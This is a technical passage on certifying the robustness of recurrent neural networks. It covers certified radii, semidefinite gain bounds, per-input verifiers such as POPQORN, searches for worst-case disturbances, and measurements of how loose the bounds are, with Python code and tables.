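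The usual summary for a whole test set is the certified accuracy at a radius ε, which is the share of sequences that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius greater than ε. Suppose a network classifies 920 of 1,000 test sequences correctly, and 610 of these have a radius above 0.2. Its accuracy is 92 per cent and its certified accuracy at 0.2 is 61 per cent. No disturbance of norm 0.2 or less can reduce the accuracy on this test set below 61 per cent. Once the semidefinite program has been solved for L, computing each radius takes only one run of the network, so a deployed classifier can do it for every new sequence. If the sensor noise in an observed sequence is smaller than the sequence's radius, the noise-free sequence would have received the same class.

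### Sequence length and pooled outputs

The norm ‖Δu‖ covers the whole sequence. A disturbance of size δ at each of N steps has norm √N δ, so a radius of 1 allows a single disturbance of size 1 or disturbances of size 0.1 at each of 100 steps. Whether the per-step guarantee actually shrinks as the sequence gets longer depends on how the classifier forms its logits.

Many classifiers average their outputs over time, which is known as mean pooling. Let ȳ be the average of y(1), …, y(N). The average of N numbers is at most their ℓ2 norm divided by √N, so

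|Δȳ| ≤ (1/N) Σ |Δy(t)| ≤ (1/√N) ‖Δy‖ ≤ (γ/√N) ‖Δu‖.

If no step changes by more than δ, then ‖Δu‖ ≤ √N δ, the two square roots cancel, and

|Δȳ| ≤ γ δ

at every length. For mean pooling L is therefore γ/√N, and the total radius grows with √N. A disturbance confined to one step has less and less influence as the sequence gets longer. Summing the outputs instead of averaging them multiplies both the margin and L by N, which leaves the radius unchanged.

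Max pooling takes the largest value of each logit over time. For logit i, this value cannot change by more than the largest |Δyᵢ(t)|, and the squares of these bounds sum to at most ‖Δy‖² over all logits. So L = γ is valid, but the radius per step shrinks as 1/√N.

### Decisions based on the last output

When the decision depends only on the last output, the gain γ still gives a valid bound, but it is looser than necessary because the underlying inequality also covers all the earlier outputs.

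The energy-to-peak gain leaves them out. Suppose that the storage function V(Δx) = Δxᵀ P Δx satisfies

V(Δx(t+1)) − V(Δx(t)) ≤ |Δu(t)|² and CᵀC ⪯ η² P.

For two runs from the same initial state, summing over the N steps gives V(Δx(N)) ≤ ‖Δu‖², and therefore

|Δy(N)|² ≤ η² V(Δx(N)) ≤ η² ‖Δu‖².

The product η²P contains two unknowns. Multiplying the condition on V by η² and renaming η²P and η²Λ as P and Λ removes it and leads to

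```
[ −P     WᵀΛ       0    ]
[ ΛW     P − 2Λ    ΛU   ]   negative semidefinite,   P ⪰ CᵀC.
[ 0      UᵀΛ      −η²I  ]
```

The term CᵀC, which was in the upper left block of the inequality for γ, now appears in a separate condition. Every solution of that inequality satisfies both new conditions, so η is never larger than γ. The bound η also holds for every sequence length.

The energy-to-peak gain still limits the total disturbance, and its guarantee per step shrinks like 1/√N. A contracting network deserves better, because old disturbances fade. For the tanh neuron with a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 1, inputs that differ by at most δ at every step give

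|Δx(t+1)| ≤ 0.8 |Δx(t)| + 0.5 δ.

The state difference can never exceed 0.5 δ/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5 δ, because at that value the decay offsets everything the new disturbance adds. For more neurons, the storage function takes the place of the absolute value. We require

V(Δx(t+1)) ≤ α V(Δx(t)) + μ |Δu(t)|²

with a decay factor α below 1, which replaces −P by −αP and η² by μ in the matrix. Applying the inequality step by step gives

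|Δy(N)|² ≤ V(Δx(N)) ≤ μ δ² (1 + α + … + αᴺ⁻¹) ≤ μ δ² / (1 − α).

The resulting peak bound, √(μ/(1 − α)), multiplies the largest disturbance of any single step and does not depend on N. Since α multiplies the unknown P, the program has to run with α fixed. Any α for which it finds a solution gives a valid bound, so a coarse search between 0 and 1 can cost tightness but not correctness. Setting α = 1 gives the energy-to-peak gain, and one function covers both:

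```python
def last_step_mu(W, U, C, alpha=1.0):
    n, m = U.shape
    P = cp.Variable((n, n), symmetric=True)
    L = cp.diag(cp.Variable(n))
    mu = cp.Variable()
    Z = np.zeros((n, m))
    M = cp.bmat([[-alpha * P, W.T @ L,    Z],
                 [L @ W,      P - 2 * L,  L @ U],
                 [Z.T,        U.T @ L,   -mu * np.eye(m)]])
    problem = cp.Problem(cp.Minimize(mu), [M << 0, P >> C.T @ C])
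    problem.solve()
    return float(mu.value) if problem.status == "optimal" else np.inf

# energy-to-peak gain:  sqrt(last_step_mu(W, U, C))
# peak bound:           sqrt(last_step_mu(W, U, C, a) / (1 - a)), smallest over a
```

For the single neuron, the energy-to-peak program has the solution P = Λ = 1 and η² = 0.25/0.36, so η ≈ 0.833. The unrolled program approached this limit for long sequences. The best decay factor for the peak bound is α = 0.8, with μ = 1.25 and a bound of √(1.25/0.2) = 2.5.

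### The neuron with a threshold

Suppose this neuron decides between two classes by comparing an output with a threshold, and the clean output is 1 away from the threshold. If the decision depends on the last output, the gain of 2.5 gives a total ℓ2 radius of 1/2.5 = 0.4, while the energy-to-peak gain of 0.833 gives 1/0.833 = 1.2. The table converts these radii into the disturbance allowed at every step and adds the two guarantees that do not depend on sequence length.

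| Length N | Last output, from γ | Last output, energy-to-peak | Last output, peak bound | Mean-pooled output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.038 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At 100 steps, the choice of inequality changes the guarantee for the same network and decision by a factor of ten. The energy-to-peak gain gives the better guarantee up to nine steps, and the peak bound does afterwards. If N is known, the finite sum 1 + α + … + αᴺ⁻¹ improves on both around the crossover. With α = 0.84, it gives a radius per step of 0.43 at N = 10, compared with 0.38 from the energy-to-peak gain and 0.40 from the peak bound.

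The peak bound and γ are both 2.5 here because a constant disturbance is the worst case for both. In larger networks they generally differ. The two last-output guarantees also protect against different disturbances. At N = 100, the peak bound allows a total norm of up to 4 if it is spread evenly, while the energy-to-peak gain allows a single spike of up to 1.2, three times what the peak bound allows. A disturbance that meets either condition cannot change the class.

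### Forecast errors from noisy sensors

For a predictor there is no margin, and the quantity of interest is how much sensor noise adds to the forecast error. The error of a noisy forecast is at most the error of the clean forecast plus the distance between the two. Dividing ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ ‖Δu‖ by √N turns both norms into root-mean-square (RMS) values, and

RMS error with noise ≤ RMS error without noise + γ · RMS noise

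holds for forecasts over any length. If the neuron with γ = 2.5 has an RMS forecast error of 0.10 on clean inputs, RMS noise of 0.02 can raise it to at most 0.15. The measured part of this sum applies only to the data on which it was measured, whereas the part with γ applies to any data.

The peak bound guarantees that if no sensor reading is off by more than 0.02, no individual forecast moves by more than 0.05. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the peak bound doesn't apply to it, but the inequality with α and μ still holds in expectation. If the noise has RMS value s at every step, the expected squared change in the forecast is at most μ s²/(1 − α), even if the noise is correlated across steps. This is pessimistic for independent noise, because the errors partly cancel. In the neuron's linear range, their RMS effect would be 0.833 s, compared with the bound of 2.5 s.

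An error in the initial state adds at most αᴺ Δx(0)ᵀ P Δx(0) to V after N steps, which limits how much of the error can remain. The bound is easy to compute but can be loose. For the neuron after ten steps, it allows 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of the squared initial error to remain, while in the linear range only about 1 per cent does.

Predictors that receive their own forecasts as inputs need a separate analysis. The feedback changes the recurrent weights from W to W + U_y C, where U_y contains the input weights for the forecast. A gain bound for the network without this feedback does not apply to the closed loop, which may not be contracting.

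### Disturbances outside the certificate

The certificate compares two sequences element by element. If a sequence of length N that alternates between 1 and −1 arrives one step late, it differs from the original by 2 at every step, and the norm of the difference is 2√N. The gain bound still holds for this pair but is far too large to be useful. Inserted or deleted elements cause the same problem because they shift everything that follows. For example, a slightly longer pause in a speech recording can move the input outside the certified region even though the words are the same.

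A network that processes text receives each word as a vector, its embedding, and the certificate measures distances between these vectors. Replacing one word is safe if the distance between the two embeddings is below the certified radius. If several words are replaced, the sum of the squared distances must be below the squared radius. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) also measured disturbances of words this way when certifying a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they require. Most points near an embedding correspond to no word, and even a harmless synonym may lie far away, so the certified radius may cover no actual substitution.

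A certificate also does not correct the clean prediction. If the network misclassifies a sequence by a wide margin, the certified radius is large, and every disturbance within that radius produces the same wrong answer. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct classifications. For a predictor, the error bound still includes the clean forecast error, however small γ is.

### Verifiers that analyse one input at a time

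Most work on certifying recurrent classifiers starts from one input sequence and a disturbance size ε and encloses everything the network could compute, without using a gain. Ko and colleagues introduced this approach for recurrent networks with POPQORN. They first find an interval that contains the argument of each neuron's activation at each step. On this interval, they bound the activation above and below by straight lines. Working back from the output to the inputs, they replace each activation by one of its lines, until every logit lies between two linear functions of the input sequence. A simple formula gives the extreme values of these functions on the ball of radius ε, and so a lower and an upper bound on each logit. If the lower bound on the winning logit is greater than the upper bound on every other logit, the class is certain for this ε. A binary search finds the largest ε that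 passes this test.

The method uses the actual operating point, unlike a global gain bound. Suppose the single neuron's input stays constant for a long time and the threshold is again 1 below the clean output. If that output is 0.5, the true radius per step is about 0.60. If the input is 2, the output settles at about 0.94, where tanh is almost flat, and the true radius is about 2.02. The peak bound gives 0.4 in both cases. For one neuron, tracking the ends of the interval from step to step gives both true values.

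In larger networks the enclosures are not exact, and their errors accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's intervals. Ko and colleagues tested networks on handwritten digits, with each image cut into 4, 7 or 14 frames. For networks with 32 hidden units, the table gives their average ℓ2 radii and the average size of the disturbances that changed the class in an attack, both per frame.

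| Frames | Plain network, certified | Plain network, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.203 | 1.38 | 0.232 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 0.105 | 1.03 | 0.140 | 1.07 |
| 14 | 0.049 | 0.76 | 0.059 | 0.91 |

The smallest harmful disturbance lies between the certified value and the attack value. For the plain networks, the ratio of attack value to certified value grows from about 7 at 4 frames to 15 at 14. Some decrease in the per-frame values is expected, since the same image is spread over more frames. Multiplying them by √N gives the total for an evenly spread disturbance. These totals stay almost constant for the attack, at 2.7 to 2.8, but fall from 0.41 to 0.18 for the certificate. This suggests that the enclosures became looser rather than the networks more fragile, although a weaker attack on longer sequences could also contribute.

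Computing time also grows with sequence length, and each new input requires a new computation. On a server with 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 inputs took Ko and colleagues about four hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for those with 14.

Later verifiers mostly tightened the enclosures, especially for the LSTM, which multiplies signals. The verifier must therefore enclose a curved surface between two planes instead of a curve between two lines. According to Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, POPQORN could handle only a limited number of neurons, and its bounds could be too loose. Its successor Cert-RNN refined the enclosures of the activations and products. Prover, from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), adapts its planes to each input and was the first to certify LSTM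 speech classifiers. It fits the upper and lower planes separately to sampled points of the surface and must then check that the surface doesn't cross them. Lin and colleagues choose both planes together to keep the volume and surface area of the solid between them small. They report higher verification accuracy than earlier methods for images, speech and sentiment analysis.

Splitting cases can also reduce the error. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start from the POPQORN bounds and find neurons whose argument could be positive or negative. They treat the two signs as separate cases, so that a ReLU is exactly linear in each. The class is certain if both cases pass verification. Because every split can double the computation, they split only a few neurons that strongly influence the winning logit.

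Lin and Hong raised the disturbance per step from 0.005 to 0.1 and applied their refinement where the unrefined bounds first failed. On images cut into sequences, with tanh networks of 64 hidden units, the unrefined method failed for all 50 test inputs at some disturbance in this range. Refinement then certified 30 of them at 8 steps but only 4 at 32 steps. For ReLU networks of the same size, the number fell from 32 to 12. Lin and Hong certify the network's own answer whether or not it is correct, so these counts are not certified accuracies. A failure means only that the method ran out of splits before it could certify the input, which may still be robust.

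Comparing these radii with those from a gain bound requires accounting for their different norms. A verifier that allows ε at every step also covers every disturbance with a total norm of ε, but not every one with a total norm of √N ε, because all of that could fall on a single step. Conversely, a total radius of r guarantees only r/√N per step. The peak bound is the closest counterpart because it also limits each step separately.

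No published study appears to have computed the stationary bound for a sequence-classification benchmark, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested only predictors, so it is unknown which approach certifies more on the same trained network. In the digit experiments, matching the average POPQORN radius of the plain networks with 32 hidden units would require a peak bound of at most 3.5 times the logit margin at 4 frames and at most 14 times at 14 frames. The per-input verifier should therefore have its clearest advantage on short sequences, where its intervals are still narrow. On long sequences, a moderate peak bound could certify more, provided that the network is contracting and the semidefinite program finds a solution.

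Verifiers such as POPQORN also handle LSTMs, which the semidefinite inequality does not directly cover. They can find weak points within a sequence, whereas a gain bound gives one number for all positions. When Ko and colleagues disturbed one pen movement of a handwritten digit at a time, late movements tolerated larger disturbances than early ones, which they attribute to each movement shifting everything drawn after it. For a plain network, the two methods combine well. The gain bound certifies every sequence that has a sufficient margin with almost no computation, and the slower verifier needs to run only on the rest.

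## Measuring how loose a bound is

No practical method computes the exact incremental gain of a realistic network, so we can only estimate how loose a certified upper bound is by comparing it with a lower bound. The factor by which the network amplifies the difference between any two input sequences is a lower bound on the gain. If the matrix inequality certifies 10 and a search finds a pair with an amplification of 8.8, the true gain is between 8.8 and 10, and the certificate is at most 14 per cent too large. A wide gap is harder to interpret, because if the best pair found reaches only 2, the certificate may be five times too large or the search may have missed the worst pair.

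### Two networks with the same certificate

Consider two tanh units with W = 0.5 I, U = (1, 1)ᵀ and C = (1, −1). Both units receive the same input, and the output is the difference between them. The norm formula gives a bound of √2 · √2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4. The matrix inequality gives γ = 2, with γ² = 4, Λ = 2I and a matrix P with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). To check this by hand, insert these values into the quadratic expression behind the matrix inequality. It simplifies to

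−(Δx₁ − Δw₁)² − (Δx₂ − Δw₂)² − (Δw₁ + Δw₂ − 2Δu)²,

which is never positive, so 2 is a valid bound.

The matrix inequality can't give a bound below 2 for these weights. Its bound also holds for a network whose first activation is the identity and whose second is always zero, since both functions have slopes in [0, 1]. That network's output obeys y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + u(t), so its gain is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

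Now suppose the tanh units have biases of 1 and −1, and the input is held at −1. The input cancels the first unit's bias, so this unit rests at 0, where tanh has slope 1. The second unit's argument is about −2.49, where the slope is 0.027. A small constant disturbance δ then shifts the first unit by 2δ in the long run and the second by about 0.03δ, so the output moves by 1.97δ. The certificate of 2 is therefore less than 2 per cent above the true gain. With biases of 2 and −2 and an input of −2, the amplification reaches 1.9995.

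If both biases are zero and the network starts from the zero state, the two units always have the same value, so the output is zero for every input and the true gain from this state is 0. (If the units start at different values, the output reacts to the input for a while, but the distance between the units at least halves at every step.) The certificate is still 2, because the biases do not appear in the matrix. The same bound is almost exact for one network and uninformative for the other. The inequality that Wang and colleagues use for feedback systems also contains the weights but not the biases, so it has the same limitation.

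### Searching for the worst pair

Drawing pairs at random is the simplest search, but it gives misleadingly low values on long sequences, as in the experiment with three tanks. With its input held at −1, the network with biases 1 and −1 amplifies a small random disturbance that is independent from step to step by a factor of about 1.13 over a long sequence, although a constant disturbance reaches 1.97. More samples hardly help when the sequence has many dimensions. A sequence of 100 steps with three inputs has 300, and the squared cosine of the angle between a random disturbance and the worst one averages 1/300. Random pairs can be enough for short sequences or networks with few inputs.

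Like Hamelbeck and Schiffer, Revay and colleagues used gradient ascent over both sequences to measure their robust recurrent networks and, with the shared initial state as an additional unknown, their recurrent equilibrium networks. The following function implements the search for a plain tanh network that starts from the zero state:

```python
import torch

def attained_gain(W, U, C, b, N, starts=20, steps=2000):
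    W, U, C, b = (torch.as_tensor(M, dtype=torch.float64)
                  for M in (W, U, C, b))

    def run(u):                                   # u has shape (N, inputs)
        x, ys = torch.zeros(len(W), dtype=u.dtype), []
        for t in range(N):
            ys.append(C @ x)
            x = torch.tanh(W @ x + U @ u[t] + b)
        return torch.stack(ys)

    best = 0.0
    for _ in range(starts):
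        u = torch.randn(N, U.shape[1], dtype=torch.float64)
        d = 0.01 * torch.randn_like(u)            # the disturbance
        u.requires_grad_(); d.requires_grad_()
        opt = torch.optim.Adam([u, d], lr=0.01)
        for _ in range(steps):
            opt.zero_grad()
            ratio = (run(u + d) - run(u)).norm() / d.norm()
            best = max(best, ratio.item())
            (-ratio).backward()
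            opt.step()
    return best
```

For the two-unit example, the result must not exceed 2, and with zero biases it must be 0. Double precision matters because the worst pairs often lie close together. In single precision, rounding errors in the outputs can be as large as the difference between the outputs, which makes the ratio meaningless.

The result of the search depends on its starting points. In the example, the network with biases 1 and −1 is least sensitive near the input 0, where both units have the same slope and their reactions cancel. For constant inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, it scales small disturbances by a factor of less than 0.1. A search confined to recorded data in this range would miss the sensitive inputs near −1 and 1.

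A more systematic search separates the input sequence from the disturbance. It can restrict itself to very small disturbances. If we divide the straight line between two input sequences into short segments, the network amplifies at least one segment as strongly as the whole line. Along a fixed input sequence, small differences obey the linear equation

Δx(t+1) = S(t) (W Δx(t) + U Δu(t)),

where the diagonal matrix S(t) contains the slopes of the activations at step t. Let G be the matrix that maps the whole disturbance to the whole output difference. Its largest singular value is the largest possible amplification along this input sequence, and the corresponding singular vector is the worst disturbance.

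We can find this vector by power iteration. Each round sends a disturbance u forward through the linearised network, sends the result back through the transposed system, as backpropagation does, and rescales it to length 1, so u is replaced by GᵀGu/‖GᵀGu‖. *Sampling Strategies for Data-Driven Inference of Input-Output System Properties* (2019) shows that a linear system with one input, one output and constant coefficients doesn't require the transposed system. We can instead reverse the output in time, feed it in as a new input and reverse the result. For a network held at a constant input, one round therefore takes two forward runs with small disturbances.

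*An Efficient Algorithm to Compute Norms for Finite Horizon, Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2020) proves that power iteration converges monotonically to the largest gain of such a linear system. Each iteration is fast, but convergence can be slow, and the method alone doesn't show how far its estimate is below the true gain. The paper therefore adds a second computation that gives upper bounds. For a network with 3 inputs and 100 steps, G has only 300 columns, so an ordinary singular value decomposition gives its norm directly. This finds the worst disturbance for the linear system, so only the choice of input sequence remains uncertain. Gradient ascent on the largest singular value can improve that choice.

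Sequence length also limits what a search can find. The table shows how much the two-unit network with biases 1 and −1 amplifies small disturbances under a constant input of −1.

| Length | Constant disturbance | Leading singular vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 1.95 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

At ten steps, even the best disturbance produces a gain about 9 per cent below the certified bound of 2, and most of this gap disappears on longer sequences. A comparison with a stationary bound therefore needs sequences much longer than the network's memory.

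Periodic inputs avoid the need to optimise every step of a long sequence. *Computation of lower bounds for the induced L2 norm of LPV systems* (2014) develops this method for linear systems whose coefficients depend on a time-varying parameter. If the parameter is periodic, the method can construct a disturbance that the system amplifies by the same factor γ in every period. This disturbance never ends and requires a particular initial state, but if the system starts from zero and the disturbance is cut off after enough periods, the amplification can still reach any factor below γ.

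In a recurrent network, the slopes S(t) take the place of the parameter. If the network is contracting and the input is periodic, the state and the slopes both become periodic over time. The search then only has to choose the input over one period and the frequency of the disturbance. In the two-unit example, the best input is nearly constant and the best frequency is zero.

### Where the looseness comes from

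The linear equation for small differences also helps to separate the causes of a gap. Instead of taking S(t) from a run of the network, we can choose the slopes freely between 0 and 1 and compute the gain of the resulting linear system. Every bound based only on the slope interval must be at least this large, because a linear function with an admissible slope is an admissible activation. The largest gain over all choices of slopes therefore lies between the true gain and the certificate:

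true gain ≤ largest gain over all slopes ≤ certified bound.

The first step contains the loss from ignoring the biases and the operating range. The second contains the loss from diagonal multipliers and a single quadratic storage function. We know all the values for three small networks. The third is the non-recurrent network of two ReLUs whose input weights form an angle of 120 degrees.

| Network | True gain | Largest gain over all slopes | Certified bound |
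|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanh units, biases 1 and −1 | at least 1.97 | 2 | 2 |
| Two tanh units, zero biases and zero initial state | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two ReLUs at 120 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1.06 |

In the first two cases, better multipliers or another storage function could not improve the bound. In the third, the multipliers cause the entire loss. For larger networks, a search over slopes gives only a lower bound on the middle value, but that is often enough. If the search reaches 9.5 and the certificate is 10, better multipliers can improve the certificate by at most 5 per cent.

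Slope intervals computed from a known input range can recover part of what the biases determine. Suppose the network with biases 1 and −1 starts from its resting state for the input 0, and its inputs stay between −0.1 and 0.1. Both slopes then stay between about 0.16 and 0.24, which lowers the bound from 2 to about 0.1, but only for inputs in this range. Separate intervals for each neuron can't express that two neurons always have the same slope, so for the network with zero biases they lower the bound but bring it to 0 only if the input range shrinks to a single value.

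Dividing the input range into smaller pieces, as in the interval method of Guo and colleagues, reduces this error. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to feedforward networks. The method treats the gradient as a computation that runs backward through the layers, and bounds each nonlinear step above and below by linear functions. Where the result is too loose, it splits the range of a neuron's argument and bounds each case separately. It measures changes by their largest component instead of the ℓ2 norm, so its bounds are not directly comparable with γ. It handles much larger networks than exact methods based on mixed-integer programming, which Shi and colleagues describe as limited to small networks, for example with tens of neurons. An unrolled recurrent network has neurons to split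 at every time step, so the number of cases can grow quickly with sequence length.

The looseness caused by diagonal multipliers is easiest to study in networks without recurrence, where the storage function plays no role. Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared multipliers on a small feedforward ReLU network. Diagonal multipliers gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528, and the complete set of incremental constraints lowered it to 1.1817. The largest gain found among ten million random pairs of inputs matched the lower value, so that bound could hardly be lowered further. The improvement was about 6 per cent, as in the 120-degree example, but two very small networks are weak evidence about networks with hundreds of neurons, for which the complete set requires far too much computation.

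A single quadratic storage function can also loosen the bound, because the same matrix P must work for every combination of slopes. Using a different P for each combination would give a tighter bound, but the program would then need an inequality for every possible transition from one combination to the next. With ten neurons whose slopes are 0 or 1, there are 1,024 combinations and more than a million transitions. No published comparison isolates this effect, so its share of the looseness in trained networks is unknown.

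Even the exact gain can be far too large for the inputs that matter in practice. The network with biases 1 and −1 has a gain of at least 1.97, but near the input 0 it amplifies disturbances by less than a twentieth of that. Better multipliers can't help here, because the bound has to hold for all inputs. Only a bound for a smaller set of inputs can be lower than the exact gain.

### Proving that a bound is exact

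Sometimes the semidefinite program yields an input that attains the bound, so no separate search is needed. Ebihara and colleagues describe a test for this in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*. They consider a feedforward network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a fixed input w₀, and bound how far the output can move if the input changes by at most ε. Since one of the two inputs is fixed, they can use the constraints that hold for a single run of a ReLU but not for the difference between two runs.

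The semidefinite program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value, whose unknown is a positive semidefinite matrix H. For an actual input w with ReLU outputs p, H contains the products of all pairs of entries of the vector (1, w, p) and has rank one. The dual also allows matrices of higher rank, which correspond to no single input and can make the bound too large. If the optimal H has rank one, the constraints guarantee that its vector describes an actual input and the correct ReLU outputs. That input attains the bound, so the bound is exact. If the optimal H has higher rank, the bound may or may not be exact.

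Ebihara and colleagues first tried the test on a random network with six ReLUs. For ε = 0.1, the program gave a bound of 0.1088 on the change of the output, and the input extracted from H changed the output by the same amount to four digits. Their second network recognises handwritten digits with 500 ReLUs, too many for the program. But for ε = 0.1 around one image, only 26 of the ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. Each of the others is always zero or always linear, so the program can handle them without multipliers. The resulting bound of 0.1416 was also exact, and it is small enough to prove that no such disturbance changes the predicted digit. The computation took 38 minutes.

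The test doesn't carry over directly to the stationary bound, because it depends on ReLU constraints that are invalid for two arbitrary runs. Unrolling the network around one fixed input sequence would avoid this problem, but the method would first have to be extended to several layers. Size would also be a serious obstacle, since a network with 26 ReLUs that can switch at each of 100 steps has 2,600 of them once unrolled.

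The optimal solution of the stationary inequality can still guide a search. In the two-unit example, the quadratic expression is zero only if Δw = Δx and Δw₁ + Δw₂ = 2Δu. An actual pair of runs can attain the bound only if the activation inequalities also hold with equality, which means each unit has slope 0 or 1. Together, these conditions require one unit to have slope 1 and the other slope 0. An input of −1 comes close to this when the biases are 1 and −1, but no input does when the biases and initial state are zero, because both units then always have the same slope.

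### Gaps measured on trained networks

Most of the published measurements come from networks that Revay and colleagues trained under a prescribed bound. Their robust recurrent networks had ten state variables and learned to predict the motion of four masses connected by springs and dampers. Revay and colleagues call the bounds "quite tight", especially for the networks limited to a gain of 3, but show the values only in a graph.

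The table lists the prescribed bounds and the largest amplifications found for two kinds of network trained by Revay and colleagues. Their recurrent equilibrium networks, with 75 state variables and 150 activations, learned to predict accelerations measured on an F-16 fighter jet while a shaker vibrated one wing. The F-16 values are for the version in which the activations can be computed one after another. Their Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks were trained to classify images under a similar constraint. These networks have no memory, so their results bear only on the activation constraints. The test error is the normalised root-mean-square error for the F-16 data and the share of wrong classifications for the images.

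| Task | Certified | Attained | Attained / certified | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration | 10 | 8.8 | 88% | 30.0% |
| F-16 vibration | 20 | 17.5 | 88% | 25.7% |
| F-16 vibration | 40 | 36.7 | 92% | 20.1% |
| F-16 vibration | 60 | 44.9 | 75% | 18.5% |
| F-16 vibration | 100 | 60.6 | 61% | 17.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.2 | 0.184 | 92% | 7.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 | 0.372 | 93% | 4.4% |
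| Handwritten digits | 0.8 | 0.715 | 89% | 2.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 0.865 | 87% | 2.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 2.912 | 58% | 1.8% |
| House numbers | 2 | 0.8 | 40% | 22.8% |

Under strict limits, the certificates are at most about 15 per cent too large. The gap widens as the limit loosens, plausibly because of the training method. In both the vibration and the digit experiments, test error falls as the limit rises, so a strict limit holds the network's gain below the level that works best for the task. Among weights with the same certificate, those with a larger true gain can then fit the data better, so training favours weights for which the certificate is tight. This effect weakens when the limit is loose. The certified values are also the limits set before training, and solving the semidefinite program again for the final weights might have narrowed the gaps.

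The searches also differed. For the vibration data, gradient ascent could choose both input sequences. For the images, Revay and colleagues used a standard attack that starts from a given image and follows the gradient of the classification loss, so it does not directly maximise the amplification. The 40 per cent for house numbers may therefore partly reflect a weak search. Revay and colleagues suggest another cause, a more restricted set of multipliers in this convolutional network, but they did not test either explanation.

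None of these results shows how tight the stationary bound is for recurrent networks trained in the ordinary way. Hamelbeck and Schiffer measured gaps of 1 to 30 per cent, but they used their unrolled bound and networks trained with a penalty on ‖W‖. For ordinary networks, the published searches provide only lower bounds. On the F-16 data, Revay and colleagues found amplifications of 980 for a plain recurrent network and 290 for an LSTM. An unconstrained equilibrium network for handwritten digits reached 239. Revay and colleagues computed no certificates for these networks, so it is unknown whether the matrix inequality would have given a bound near these values, a much larger one or none at all.

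## When no finite bound comes out

If the solver finds no suitable P and Λ, `gain_bound` returns infinity. The network's gain may really be infinite, or there may be an error in the setup. The effect of the network's past may also fade over time without any quadratic storage function being able to prove it. Examining the recurrent weights usually narrows down the cause.

### What the recurrent weights decide

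Without the terms for the inputs and outputs, the matrix inequality becomes

```
[ −P     WᵀΛ    ]
[ ΛW     P − 2Λ ]   negative definite.
```

Suppose P and Λ satisfy this condition. Multiplying both by a large enough number makes the margin outweigh CᵀC, and a large enough γ then outweighs the terms with U. In their 2020 paper, Revay and colleagues use this argument to prove that a finite bound exists for every choice of input and output weights. Rescaling the inputs or outputs therefore cannot make an infeasible program feasible.

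For a positive definite P, the condition is equivalent to

P + Λ W P⁻¹ Wᵀ Λ ≺ 2Λ,

where ≺ means that the right side minus the left is positive definite. If P = Λ, this reduces to ‖Λ^½ W Λ^−½‖ < 1. The norm of W must be below 1 after a suitable rescaling of each hidden unit. Without rescaling, this is the familiar test ‖W‖ < 1, which is therefore sufficient. It isn't necessary, because another scaling may succeed. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) has norm 2.06, but rescaling brings its norm as close to 0.5 as we like. A suitable scaling always exists if the matrix of absolute values |Wᵢⱼ| has only eigenvalues of modulus below 1. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* also uses a diagonal P for a comparison system of this non-negative kind, as *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) sets out for a general class of recurrent networks.

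A full matrix P can give a finite bound when no diagonal scaling does. Let both rows of W be (0.9, −0.9), with U = (1, 1)ᵀ and C = (1, −1). Every diagonal rescaling of W has a norm of at least 1.8. But the matrix inequality holds for Λ = 10 I, γ = 10 and a matrix P with rows (10, −10) and (−10, 10), because the quadratic form of P depends only on the difference between the two units.

To show that no P and Λ exist, it is enough to find one unstable choice of slopes. The condition must hold for linear activations with any slopes between 0 and 1, so if S is the diagonal matrix of these slopes, all eigenvalues of SW must have modulus below 1. The following function checks the sufficient conditions and then searches for such a counterexample:

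```python
def diagnose(W, beta=1.0, tries=10000):
    W = beta * W
    rho = lambda M: max(abs(np.linalg.eigvals(M)))
    if np.linalg.norm(W, 2) < 1 or rho(abs(W)) < 1:
        return "a finite bound exists"
    rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
    slopes = [np.ones(len(W))]
    slopes += [rng.integers(0, 2, len(W)) for _ in range(tries)]
    for s in slopes:
        if rho(s[:, None] * W) >= 1:
            return s                     # an unstable choice of slopes
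    return "undecided"
```

If it reports that a finite bound exists while `gain_bound` returns infinity, the problem is in the program or the solver. If it returns a vector of slopes, no bound based on the slope interval can be finite, unless the inputs cannot reach the unstable part of the state or the output does not depend on that part. The network itself may still have a finite gain, because its activations may never have those slopes at the same time.

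### A unit that latches

A tanh unit with recurrent weight 1.2 has infinite gain. Let x(t+1) = tanh(1.2 x(t) + u(t)) and y(t) = x(t). With zero input, the unit has stable states at about 0.659 and −0.659, and an unstable one at 0. A short input can push it from one stable state to the other, and it stays there after the input ends.

Two inputs are enough to confirm this. Both runs start at 0.659 and receive a single pulse, −0.78 in one and −0.80 in the other, followed by zeros. The first pulse leaves the state at about 0.01, and it climbs back to 0.659. The second leaves it at about −0.01, and it falls to −0.659. The inputs differ by 0.02 in total, but the outputs settle 1.32 apart. The amplification is about 2,100 after 1,000 steps and 21,000 after 100,000. It grows like √T, so no finite γ bounds it for every sequence length.

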